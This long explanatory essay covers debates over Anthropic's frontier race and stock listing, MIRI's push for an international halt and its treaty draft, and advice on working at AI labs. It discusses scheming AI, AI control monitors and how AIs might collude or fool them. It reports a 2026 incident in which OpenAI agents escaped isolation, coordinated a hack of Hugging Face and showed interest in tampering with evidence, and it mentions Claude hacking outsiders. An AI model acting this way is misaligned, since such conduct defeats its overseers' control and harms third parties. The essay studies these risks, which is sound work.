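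### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

Early supporters of Anthropic often believed that it would stay close behind the leading labs without overtaking them. People still disagree about whether it ever promised to do so.

In a 2022 interview, Dario Amodei said Anthropic had to build models close to the state of the art because it could not otherwise study the safety problems of advanced systems. He added that it should not race ahead, build bigger models than other organisations or stir up excitement about giant models. In March 2023 the company wrote that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It said it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research until the gap between Claude and the best public models narrowed.

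Some supporters heard something firmer in private. According to the rationalist writer Gwern Branwen, Moskovitz came away from talking to Amodei believing that no Anthropic launch would meaningfully advance the frontier. Others in the safety community had the same impression. Anthropic gave investors a different message in a fundraising document that leaked in April 2023. The company planned to build a model ten times as capable as the strongest AI then available, and it predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

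On 4 March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and announced that the largest version, Opus, beat its rivals on most of the common benchmarks. Critics on LessWrong considered this a broken promise. Defenders replied that Anthropic had never published such a promise, and that stating a current intention is different from making a binding commitment. Anthropic had also arguably kept its word, because OpenAI's GPT-4 was a year old, Opus beat it narrowly on several tests, and a newer version of GPT-4 scored higher than Opus on some of them.

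That last defence was reasonable in March 2024, but it doesn't cover what came later. By October 2026 Amodei was writing about Anthropic's "several-month model lead" over its competitors, and said he had "learned repeatedly" that a company drives the race to the top far more effectively from the frontier. He was honest about having changed his mind, but people who had joined, funded or recommended Anthropic because it would hang back were relying on an unwritten understanding that nobody could enforce.

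### The charge of moderate accelerationism

Remmelt Ellen, who helps run AI Safety Camp, a research programme for newcomers to the field, thinks the trouble started before the company existed. In a 2025 essay, he called Anthropic's leading researchers "moderate accelerationists", people who sped up AI while giving flawed safety reasons for doing so.

His main evidence comes from Karen Hao's history of OpenAI. After the language model GPT-2, Amodei wanted to train its successor on all 10,000 of the specialised chips that Microsoft was about to deliver, when researchers considered a few dozen chips a large project. Some colleagues argued for growing more gradually. Amodei thought OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but not release the result immediately, and use its lead to make the model safe. In January 2020 Amodei, Kaplan, Brown and McCandlish, four of Anthropic's seven future founders,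 helped write a paper on "scaling laws". It showed how a language model's performance improves with more data, more computing power and greater size, and any rival could use the published results.

Ellen rejects the defence that somebody else would have done it anyway. Google had invented the underlying technology, yet its head of AI research could not persuade its executives to pool their efforts until ChatGPT frightened them. Ellen guesses that without OpenAI, a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later, and that Amodei's circle removed most of the obstacles. He also accuses Anthropic of competing on capabilities, lobbying to limit its own accountability and building ties with the US military.

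The "few years" is only a guess, and Ellen says he is writing a countercase, not a balanced assessment. In Hao's account, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever also pushed for scale for their own reasons, so OpenAI might well have built something like GPT-3 without Amodei. But the essay exposes a weakness in the plan of getting ahead in order to be careful. Amodei's team helped OpenAI gain a lead, and within about a year many of them had left and had no say in how OpenAI used it. Founding their own company removed that risk but added a competitor.

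### Calvin and Amodei

In October 2026 Amodei publicly defended the whole record after a leak of a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote on 19 October that the company's response to the resulting anger was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the matter. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei's reply two days later drew more than 800,000 views.

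Calvin had listed nine things that he found hard to square with Anthropic's talk of safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sets them out along with Amodei's answers. Four are about speed:

- a team designing the company's own chips
- deals for $500 billion worth of computing power
- heavy spending of its own computing power on speeding up AI research
- an estimate that Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks

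Amodei called these ordinary business that predated his recent calls to slow the industry down.

Anthropic changed its responsible scaling policy, dropping its promise to stop unilaterally if it could not show that its models were safe. It also wrote a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on the models it uses internally. Amodei defended both as necessary flexibility.

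Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the other three matters better and took responsibility for them. The company had written to Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and later walked the letter back. It had also said that "you can't do safety from second place". Its draft bill would have overridden significant parts of state law while, in Calvin's view, making it extremely hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system.

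He then gave nine examples of his own from the past year, all of which he said had hurt the company. Anthropic had played a key role in SB 53, a California safety law, when supporting regulation was politically risky. It had built biological safeguards so strict that biologists joke about them and rivals use them as a selling point against it. It had its powerful Mythos models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger protections against hacking. In the intervening months it gave access only to selected organisations that defend computer systems against attack. He estimated that the delay had used up a significant part of the company's lead. His other examples were an essay on AI policy, a clash with the US Department of War, support for controls on chip exports, a refusal to sell to firms under Chinese control, long public reports on its models,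 and a gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions cost Anthropic a lot, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them. He concludes that a company can be both "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

The two lists barely overlap. Most of Amodei's examples are about misuse, disclosure or politics, while Calvin's are mainly about how fast Anthropic is going and what could make it stop. Only the Mythos delay bears directly on speed, and it held back a release, not research. A reader can therefore accept every item on Amodei's list and still share Calvin's worry. In November 2026, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an estimate that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before.

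Nate Soares, MIRI's president, proposed a different test on 19 November in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He wrote that he was unsure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone if you think you can do it more safely than your competitors. But he argued that anyone who does so takes on a greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to require it. By that standard, a safer product counts for little unless it makes the race easier to end.

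### Who gains from the share listing

The listing turned a long-standing question about influence into one about very large sums of money. Lichtenberg (2026) found in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that the founders hold nearly identical stakes of about 240 million shares each. All seven have pledged 80% of their stakes to philanthropy. Pollard values the pledge at $112 billion at the listing price. For comparison, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has directed a little over $8 billion since 2014.

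Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, notes that Anthropic's filing describes the founders' pledges as voluntary and revocable, with the timing and recipients undecided. She also explains that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still help decide how the controlling votes are cast.

Many of the company's 5,300 employees will also be rich, and Anthropic matches their gifts of shares to charity. Pollard reports that observers expect charities with ties to effective altruism to see some of the biggest increases in donations. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally, but the nonprofit could still benefit whenever the shares go up.

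In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, published on the day of the listing, Williams (2026) argues that effective altruists have grown too close to AI companies, and too open to handing the future over to AI, to lead the opposition to either. He wants humanists, people who put human beings first, to lead it instead.

Effective altruists had already been making a version of the financial argument. In early 2026, one of them described a loop in which the movement told people that AI safety mattered most, some of those people joined Anthropic and grew wealthy from their shares, and they would now fund the groups meant to keep watch on the company. This can go wrong even if everyone acts in good faith. Employees will naturally support research that fits their view of the problem, so groups that evaluate models may be well funded while groups that want Anthropic stopped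 lack money. The writer compared this to a drug company paying for the institute that tests its drugs. Even an honest institute would find it harder to announce that a drug did not work.

Another effective altruist added that outsiders are entitled to discount the movement's views on AI, just as they would its views on cryptocurrency or on Asana, the software company Moskovitz co-founded. The conflict over Asana hardly matters because effective altruists campaign about AI, not office software. OpenAI would have every reason to bring up the shares whenever they criticised it.

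Robinson replies that people are mistaking one cause for the whole movement. He told AFP, in a report carried by eNCA, that it would be "false to say EA is AI safety", since global health and development have received much more money than AI for years. But this doesn't address Williams's worry, which is about the people who do work on AI. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects his organisation to grow a lot but not to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role", which is some comfort to anyone worried about a single funder. Governments and older foundations such as Hewlett and MacArthur have also started to pay for work on AI safety and governance, and their money doesn't depend on Anthropic's share price.

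The best evidence against Williams is that people with links to effective altruism keep attacking the company. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a statement about Anthropic's risk-taking that came out the day before the listing and has gathered more than 1,000 signatures, including from Nobel laureates. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy. So money from a major Anthropic investor did not stop the Center from criticising the company, though those grants date from years before the listing.

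The loop argument includes predictions that could settle whether its worry is right. If it is, then within five years money from Anthropic shares will make up more than 40% of the funding for AI safety nonprofits, and groups that call for binding limits on frontier AI will grow more slowly than the rest. If most of the funding comes from outside the industry, and the groups it pays for produce findings that lead to binding limits on Anthropic, the worry was wrong. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so most of the money has yet to arrive.

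## MIRI's call to halt AI development

Soares judges Anthropic by whether it helps to end the race. MIRI adopted that goal late. Yudkowsky and his co-founders, Brian and Sabine Atkins, first set out to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because he assumed that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. He soon decided he was completely wrong, and by about 2003 he had turned the organisation towards alignment. Two decades later it was asking governments to stop frontier AI development everywhere.

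### The research that stalled

Today's AI systems are trained by gradient descent, which adjusts billions of numbers inside a network, a little at a time, until its outputs score better. Nobody designs the resulting mechanism, and people can understand very little of it. In 2017 MIRI began looking for another way to build AI, so that people could follow a system's thinking from the start. It kept most of this work private.

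Soares conceded in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed", since neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the theory was flawed, or the problem was simply too hard. He thought progress had been too slow to help before powerful AI arrived. Several staff left. MIRI's leaders remained just as pessimistic about nearly everyone else's alignment proposals. Open Philanthropy, the main funder of the engagement strategy, also supplied about two-thirds of that year's donations to MIRI, the strategy's sternest critic.

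MIRI's failure to solve alignment is weaker evidence about the problem in general than it looks. Its researchers were among the people who had thought longest about alignment, but they had tried an approach that hardly anyone else was taking.

On April Fools' Day 2022 Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity". The title was a joke, but he was serious about the pessimism. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that people should aim to die with slightly more dignity. He measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, so each doubling of the odds adds one unit. Improving the odds from 1:1,000 to 2:1,000 (from about a 0.1% chance to 0.2%) therefore counts as much as improving them from 1:2 to 1:1 (from about 33% to 50%). By this measure, someone who thinks humanity is almost certainly doomed still has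 a reason to work. Yudkowsky also argued against lying and desperate schemes, because only people who had stayed honest and clear-headed could make use of a hopeful development if one came.

Other people at MIRI were less certain. In a survey the year before, five of its researchers gave estimates of the chance of an AI disaster that ranged from 66% to 98%. Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, granted for the sake of argument that the odds were terrible and that people should try to raise them, but found the slogan depressing. He preferred "play to your outs", a card player's phrase for making the moves that win if the right card comes up.

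### Why MIRI turned to governments

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought it asked for too little. He wrote in TIME that the moratorium had to be worldwide and indefinite, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. The article was the magazine's most visited page for a week.

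A year earlier, he had argued that people can't simply decide not to build advanced AI, because chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. If the leading companies held back, he thought, weaker ones would get there a few years later. In its 2024 strategy, MIRI explained that its leaders now had less hope of a technical solution, partly because GPT-4 had impressed them, and more hope of a political one, because ordinary people and officials were taking the danger seriously. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened a Senate forum by asking everyone for their probability of doom.

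Malo Bourgon, the new chief executive, put policy and communications ahead of research. He wrote that policy efforts were "very unlikely to save us", but thought every other plan he knew of was even less likely to do so. In the same document, a colleague disagreed. They thought MIRI's real advantage was research, and that stronger technical evidence, aimed at regulators and decision-makers in the labs, would do more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. An EA Forum reader feared that MIRI would fail at politics and also discourage people from doing technical work.

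MIRI's communications plan, published later in 2024, stated its aim as "Shut it Down". Friendly advisers had told MIRI's staff to be more diplomatic. The staff replied that many people at other organisations agreed with them privately but softened the message in public, so somebody ought to say it directly. They also feared that the usual legislative bargaining would weaken a strong law until it was useless.

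### Goals nobody chose

Yudkowsky made the case for this pessimism in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of some forty reasons to expect disaster. He expects disaster even though he would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He says alignment is possible in principle, and he thinks that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could build a safe superintelligence in six months.

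His argument begins with gradient descent, which rewards a system's outputs, even though many different inner goals can produce the same outputs during training. Evolution is his main example. For a very long time, natural selection favored humans who left more descendants, but people did not come to want as many descendants as possible. They wanted food, sex and status, and once they invented contraception, they used it. In the same way, he argues, a developer can know exactly what a system was rewarded for without knowing what it will pursue in new circumstances.

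Most goals then give an AI reason to avoid being switched off, since it could hardly achieve anything afterwards, and to acquire money and computing power, which help with nearly everything. MIRI tried and failed to write down a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to cause the shutdown.

Paul Christiano, who himself expects a substantial risk of AI takeover, disputed the comparison with evolution in a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky's list. He thinks animal breeding is a better comparison because developers, unlike natural selection, can watch what they are shaping and change course. If breeders had selected humans for friendliness and a willingness to accept correction, he finds it quite plausible that humans would have those traits. Will MacAskill made a similar objection in his 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. MIRI has since used the breeding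 comparison in its 2026 advertising campaign to argue that developers have little control.

Recent language models have given optimists some evidence. Early writers on alignment expected that explaining human values to a machine would be very hard, yet chatbots understand those values rather well and mostly do what users ask. In *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, a LessWrong writer who finds MIRI's basic argument compelling adds that nobody needs to teach the first advanced systems all of ethics. The writer expects companies to want AI that follows instructions, and such a system would let people correct it as it improves. According to the post, Christiano's relative optimism rests on a similar idea.

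Yudkowsky had already answered this by arguing that training corrects an AI's false beliefs, because they lead to failed predictions, but does not correct wrong aims if the AI behaves well in every test. Its abilities should therefore carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour does. This explains how a system could understand human values well and still not act on them, but it does not show that this will happen. The breeding comparison gives some reason to think that careful selection changes the odds, though it is weakened by the fact that an AI, unlike a dog, may know what it is being selected for.

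### From weak systems to strong ones

Developers can't train an AI on failures that would kill everyone. They have to train and test it where failure is survivable, then trust that its good behaviour will hold where failure isn't. Yudkowsky expects many problems to appear only after that change. An AI has no real option of overpowering its makers until it is strong enough, and no reason to fake good behaviour until it understands that they are checking. If developers train it against a detector of bad thoughts, they teach it partly to have better thoughts and partly to have thoughts that the detector misses.

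Buck Shlegeris, a former MIRI researcher who now leads Redwood Research, accepts much of MIRI's argument in an approach he and his colleagues call AI control. They assume that a model may be scheming against them and try to arrange its work so that it can't do serious damage even if it is. For example, a weaker model that they trust more checks its output, and people review whatever seems suspicious. They hope to get a great deal of safety research out of models that are very capable but still containable.

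Yudkowsky doubts that checkers of this sort would work for long. In his 2022 list he argued that sufficiently intelligent AIs would find ways to make deals with each other, and that people can't judge a plan if its success depends on facts they don't know. MIRI's sympathisers also say that any system able to do the hard parts of alignment research is already too dangerous to rely on. In the discussion of instruction-following AI, one of them argued that a machine that can help with alignment must be about as creative as humanity, and that the process that produced it probably won't stop at that level.

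Shlegeris expects a period in which AI is strong enough to do valuable research but weak enough to contain, and he wants to prolong it. MIRI expects this period to be very short or not to exist. AI has since become very useful in research, which counts against the strongest version of MIRI's view, that no such period exists. It is much less clear whether people can reliably contain these models.

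In 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents set up their own message board, although the company had meant to keep them sealed off from one another and from the internet. *Do not accept*, the website of MIRI's campaign, recounts that some 700 of them took part in hacking Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and managed to run code on its servers. Investigators, including Ajeya Cotra, formerly of Open Philanthropy, found that one agent in five had shown interest in tampering with the evidence.

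MIRI has good reason to cite the incident. A leading lab wrongly believed it had contained its agents, and the agents cooperated in something their developers did not want. But the agents were also limited enough that people could discover the failure, investigate it and publish the results, and Christiano expects researchers to learn from early failures of this kind. Yudkowsky warned in 2022 that a problem patched in weaker systems may return in stronger ones. Anyone trying to learn from the attack therefore needs to know whether OpenAI removed the cause or only this symptom, and a few months without another attack would not settle that.

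### The first critical try

Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from having no second chance. Science usually advances through failure, and he thinks researchers would solve alignment within a hundred years if they had unlimited retries. But if the first AI capable of killing everyone has goals incompatible with human survival, nobody would be left to try again.

Christiano agrees that people must get the first critical try right, but he thinks Yudkowsky conflates this with the claim that they can learn nothing useful from experiments and failures beforehand. He also expects AI systems to speed up alignment research before any of them can defeat humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in their 2025 book that engineers can learn a great deal before the critical moment and still fail, because the conditions afterwards are different. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which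 designers can test extensively on the ground but usually can't reach to repair if it fails in space.

Joe Carlsmith tried to put numbers on the whole argument in 2021, while he was at Open Philanthropy. He split it into six steps, covering a disaster by 2070:

- Building AI systems that plan and act with advanced abilities becomes feasible.
- People have strong incentives to build them.
- Making them safe is much harder than making unsafe ones that still look attractive.
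- Some of them seek power in high-impact ways.
- They gain enough of it to disempower humanity.
- This is an existential catastrophe.

He gave each step a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened. His estimates ranged from 40% to 95%, and multiplying them gave about 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%. The total depends heavily on confidence in each step. Six steps at 95% each give 74%, while six at 80% give 26%. According to one participant in the LessWrong discussion, MIRI's leaders are nearly certain because they give a whole set of claims about advanced AI a probability of 95% or more, while many alignment researchers would give most of the same claims about 80%.

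MIRI's defenders say the argument needs fewer steps. The LessWrong writer who favours instruction-following AI reduces it to two claims, that people will build AI that is smarter than they are and pursues its own goals, and that those goals won't match human ones closely enough. It hardly matters whether the takeover lasts a day or a century. The writer also thinks many people overlook how much of MIRI's pessimism is about people. A careful team might align an AI, but the actual teams will be racing each other, quarrelling and cutting corners. This seems to me the most persuasive part of the case because it doesn't depend on any theory of what a superintelligence is like.

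Some critics think MIRI's confidence is unjustified. One, who puts the risk of extinction this century below 20%, complained in a comment on the 2024 communications plan that MIRI's theory makes no predictions that anyone could check before the catastrophe. Another recalled that Yudkowsky used to expect a small group to write a self-improving AI, and that he had dismissed the neural networks that produced today's systems. A defender replied that endpoints can be easier to predict than the path to them, just as the climate in 2100 is easier to predict than the weather next month. But someone who can forecast the climate in 2100 can usually say something about 2040. Yudkowsky's poor forecasts about how people would build AI don't refute his argument about what happens afterwards, but they are a good reason to give it a probability below 95%.

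### What this means for safety teams

In "Death with Dignity", Yudkowsky imagined a safety researcher at a lab finding signs that a model is planning to deceive its operators. Managers ask what to do, but nobody knows how to build a model that won't deceive them. Rivals are close behind and the evidence is inconclusive, so the company carries on. If it did stop, he expected a less careful company to cause the disaster about a year later. MIRI said in 2024 that most alignment researchers were working on topics unrelated to the central difficulties or were assuming those difficulties away.

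On this view, even a very good safety team achieves little unless someone outside the company can stop all AI developers at once. Its members may also do harm, because they bring talent to the company and, as Hoffman argued about the OpenAI grant in 2017, their presence can serve as an endorsement. Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote on the EA Forum that founding DeepMind and OpenAI had been a bad idea, though he added that starting such a company can't always be wrong, since humanity should eventually build advanced AI.

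In late 2025, MIRI listed safety teams at the labs among the allies it wanted to stay in touch with. In TIME, Yudkowsky was almost sympathetic towards researchers who expect a catastrophe but keep working because others would continue without them. He called this a collective action problem and asked the rest of humanity to help the industry get out of it.

If alignment is only moderately hard, persuading these teams to leave would be a serious mistake, although even someone optimistic about alignment can worry about lending a company credibility.

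### The treaty

In the 2023 article, Yudkowsky called on governments to shut down all large computer clusters, track every advanced chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI. The cap would fall as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden cluster, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear retaliation.

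That sentence drew more attention than the rest of the article. On the EA Forum, where the article was posted as *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one reader accepted that a treaty might need enforcement but objected that this meant attacking countries that had never signed it. Yudkowsky conceded that most treaties bind only their signatories, but cited Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. He denied that he had proposed using nuclear weapons first. He argued that all law ultimately rests on force and that it is better to admit this. He also wrote that he didn't expect any government to adopt the plan.

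MIRI's governance researchers turned the idea into a legal text in 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would halt dangerous advances and leave people free to use current AI applications that are safe. The main limit is on training:

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
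|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed, but developers must declare it and accept monitoring |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips | Allowed only in a monitored facility |

Outside estimates put the computing power used to train GPT-4, released in 2023, at about twenty times the agreement's upper limit. The coalition would track chips and inspect how their owners used them, because its members would not trust each other. It would also forbid research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Members could punish violators with sanctions and escalate to sabotage and the destruction of hardware.

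Large data centres are easier to police than research on algorithms. When readers of Astral Codex Ten argued about whether America and China would cheat, one predicted that both would build hidden clusters, and another replied that each country's spies would probably find the other's. Someone else raised the problem of better algorithms. The first reasoning models came mostly from further training of models that companies already had, which took little computing power, and firms can keep such methods secret. The research ban is meant to cover this work, but inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can find out what a few engineers are working on.

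People with views close to Shlegeris's have proposed a rival agreement, which they call "Plan A" or a controlled takeoff. Governments would bring the race under control, then let AI advance slowly to the strongest level that people could still supervise, and use it to work on alignment. Some supporters have run war games in which a long halt often broke down as countries or companies pulled out. They also object that MIRI's treaty has no exit plan and would slow useful safety research.

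MIRI's sympathisers answer that the treaty's governing body could relax the limits once developers had credible evidence of safety. Yudkowsky and Soares would go further. They want humanity to use the time to enhance human intelligence, or to run human minds on computers, and leave alignment to the people who result. That could take decades, and many who would support a pause of a few years won't support one that long. The two plans start with almost the same steps, because under either, governments would have to find the chips and agree on who may use them. As a fallback, MIRI asks governments and labs to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop AI development later if they decide they must.

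### The book

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares took the case to the general public with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached seventh place on the New York Times nonfiction list. According to MIRI (2025), journalists either called the book a must-read or dismissed it. Its endorsers included former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, political strategist Steve Bannon and actor Whoopi Goldberg. Members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking, though MIRI said it remained to be seen how much action would follow.

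Reviewers who shared MIRI's fear were often frustrated with the book. MacAskill had hoped the authors would update their arguments for modern machine learning and answer their critics, and felt they had not. He also thought the book's story depended on a sudden leap in AI's abilities. MIRI's leaders say it doesn't, because the gap between people and a superintelligence will be enormous however AI gets there. Bourgon told the Clearer Thinking podcast that "Einstein, but for everything" understates the gap, which he compares to the one between an average person and a mouse or an ant.

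The book cost far more to produce and promote than it earned. MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025, and at the end of the year it held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. MIRI raised just over $1.8 million and secured a matching grant. It is still tiny compared with the companies it wants to stop.

### "Do not accept"

On 10 November 2026, nine days before Anthropic's share listing, LessWrong users argued about MIRI's new advertising campaign. MIRI made it with the agency Don't Panic, for cinemas and for outdoor sites in New York. The campaign presents the AI race as terms and conditions that nobody agreed to. One term is "You accept that we don't understand how they work", and another has the public accept that AI will very likely kill everyone. Visitors can add their names to a list of people who refuse the terms.

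In *rcc's Shortform*, the LessWrong user rcc (2026) liked the idea of an emotional appeal but thought the film's was misdirected. The film shows that superintelligence threatens everything people love but doesn't explain why, so rcc argued that it mostly persuades viewers that extinction would be bad, which they already believed. It also doesn't define superintelligence, and many Americans may now confuse it with "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Other users defended the film. One thought plenty of people already distrusted AI companies and would look for the arguments after the film had moved them. Another thought any advertising was better than none, because having none suggests that few people really care.

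These objections are guesses about how strangers will react, and MIRI had acknowledged a year earlier that it needed someone to measure which messages work. MIRI has also changed its position on protests, which its 2024 plan left to other groups. By 2026 it was collecting pledges to march in Washington for an international pause. The march will happen only if 100,000 people pledge to attend.

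## Career advice about jobs at AI labs

Hundreds of people have had to decide whether to accept a job at an AI lab, and 80,000 Hours, effective altruism's careers adviser, has published guidance for them since 2023. It acknowledges in a footnote that it has ties to the companies it writes about. Holden Karnofsky co-founded 80,000 Hours' largest funder, Coefficient Giving, and his wife, Daniela Amodei, owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

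### What 80,000 Hours recommends

In June 2023, 80,000 Hours summed up its view of jobs at the leading labs as "it's complicated". It had asked 22 well-informed people whether someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe should be open to jobs that also advance capabilities. Eleven answered, and they disagreed. The staff thought OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seemed "reasonably inclined towards safety" and weren't sure which to recommend.

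Events over the following year made them more worried about the labs, and in May 2024 they decided to revise the article. Arden Koehler (2024) presented the new version that August in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* The verdict was still "it's complicated", but the advice on particular jobs had changed.

| Kind of job | June 2023 | August 2024 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Many of these jobs could mainly reduce risk | Some are among the highest-impact jobs anywhere for people who suit them, even at a company that makes things more dangerous overall |
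| Information security | "Particularly excited" about people doing this | Probably good for the world however irresponsible the company is |
| Governance | Labs need more people to write internal policies and work out what to lobby for | Recommends some of these jobs, but warns that companies are helping to write their own rules |
| Capabilities research | Probably harmful overall, though many jobs, especially junior ones, would do no harm | Avoid it unless you trust the company enough to "feel awesome" about helping it |
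| Marketing and fundraising | Somewhat likely to be harmful | Avoid on the same terms, along with sales, design, HR and operations |

80,000 Hours changed its advice most for ordinary jobs. In 2023 it applied the "feel awesome" test to commercial roles and a few kinds of technical work, such as making very large models cheaper to train. It also guessed that it was right to recommend some jobs that could harmfully advance capabilities. Since 2024 it has applied the test to the vast majority of jobs at a lab.

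By September 2026, the live version of 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) had changed little since the revision. It still named the leading companies "as of summer 2024" and suggested that they might build transformative AI "in the next few decades". Anthropic, meanwhile, estimated that Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI development work. The timeline badly needed updating, because much of the advice depends on how much time is left before transformative AI.

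### The case for taking the job

Safety researchers inside a lab get stronger models, more computing power and more information than outsiders. People who write safety policies work alongside the staff who must follow them. For example, in late 2026 Anthropic advertised a residency for professors, founders and senior engineers who want to move into AI safety. Residents spend six weeks to six months on a safety problem, with a mentor, access to frontier models and their own computing budget. They need no background in machine learning, and Anthropic pays them at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year.

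People also take these jobs to learn. In *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, someone about to join a lab's safety team listed first the chance to see from the inside how companies develop AI, which makes it easier to predict where AI is going. 80,000 Hours thinks that skills and contacts can matter more than direct impact early in a career. One of its anonymous advisers used this to defend even capabilities jobs, arguing that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would add only 1/6,000 to the effort, while the experience might prepare that person to lead a new area of safety research. 80,000 Hours is wary of this argument because people could use it to justify unethical work.

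Karnofsky made a broader case in July 2025, six months after joining Anthropic, in an interview with Rob Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast. Like Amodei, he argued that a competitive lab can get its rivals to copy its safety measures, provided they are cheap. He compared this with Open Philanthropy's work on farm animals. Campaigners had found it far easier to get companies to promise cage-free eggs than to get a law passed, because the change cost the companies little and the protests were bad publicity. Those campaigners didn't work for the egg companies, which makes the comparison odd for someone recommending lab jobs, but Karnofsky thinks outside groups can do just as much good as insiders.

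Karnofsky also rejected the idea that the labs all wish they could slow down and are only racing because the others are. When Wiblin asked what would happen if Anthropic dropped out, Karnofsky considered a stronger hypothetical, in which everyone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous stays away from the companies. He expected that progress would slow a little, because fewer talented people would be working on capabilities, but that the remaining companies would pick up the investment and much of the talent. He would like AI to move more slowly, but he thought this would be a bad way to slow it.

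80,000 Hours gives less weight to the claim that somebody else would do the job anyway. A company that makes someone an offer presumably expects that person to do better work than the runner-up, and if the work is harmful, doing it better causes more harm. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that labs are short of talent. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, estimates that only a few thousand technical experts know how to pursue superintelligence, which makes each of them harder to replace. One reader of Koehler's post thought the guidance had overlooked that a capabilities researcher who worries about safety may cooperate more with the safety team and raise concerns the runner-up would not.

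### The case for refusing it

Joe Rogero tells software engineers who ask about working at a frontier lab that they shouldn't. His *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab*, published on MIRI's website in June 2025, argues that the labs' main product is research that brings superhuman AI closer, and that none of them is on track to make such AI safe.

He thinks most safety work at a lab either helps the company build its next model or gives it an excuse to, though he doesn't expect the lab to force its safety researchers to work on capabilities. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Most people in the field count it as an alignment technique, but it also made chatbots much easier to sell. 80,000 Hours uses the same example but guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk on balance. Neel Nanda, who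 leads a safety team at Google DeepMind, thinks almost any useful safety research will also advance capabilities, because customers prefer a model that doesn't deceive them. In a comment on Koehler's post, he suggested asking how much a project advances capabilities relative to safety.

Rogero also doubts that insiders can do much in an emergency. Labs reserve their most sensitive information for senior staff, so a new recruit is unlikely to see the crucial evidence. A whistleblower can usually act only once, and may wait too long for evidence that would convince an outsider. Rogero thinks steering the company from within is even harder, because many safety-minded people tried it at OpenAI and eventually left. He dismisses the idea that labs are good places to learn, arguing that anyone they hire could already do good research elsewhere and would get little mentoring at a lab. Anthropic's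 residency now provides some mentoring, but only to people already distinguished in another field.

A job can also change what a person believes. Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted warned that employees may come to worry less about AI simply because their colleagues are calm about it. If the company is in fact too relaxed, that change is for the worse. High pay and shares that employees receive over several years make it harder to leave. 80,000 Hours suggests keeping friends and savings outside the company and being ready to resign. One reader thought this advice was too easy to misread, since most people will assume they can resist such pressures, and proposed telling 95% of those who could get a lab job not to take it.

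On LessWrong, one critic asked Rogero how anyone would align the leading labs' AI if no alignment researchers worked there. Rogero replied that outsiders could do the research and publish it, and that Anthropic could not heed its own researchers for long if they advised against training the next model. Another critic thought he was being selectively fatalistic, and argued that a new employee who raises a lab's chance of aligning a superintelligence from 20% to 20.01% has done something extraordinary. A defender of Rogero's position answered that the same employee might speed up the lab and leave independent researchers less time to find a solution.

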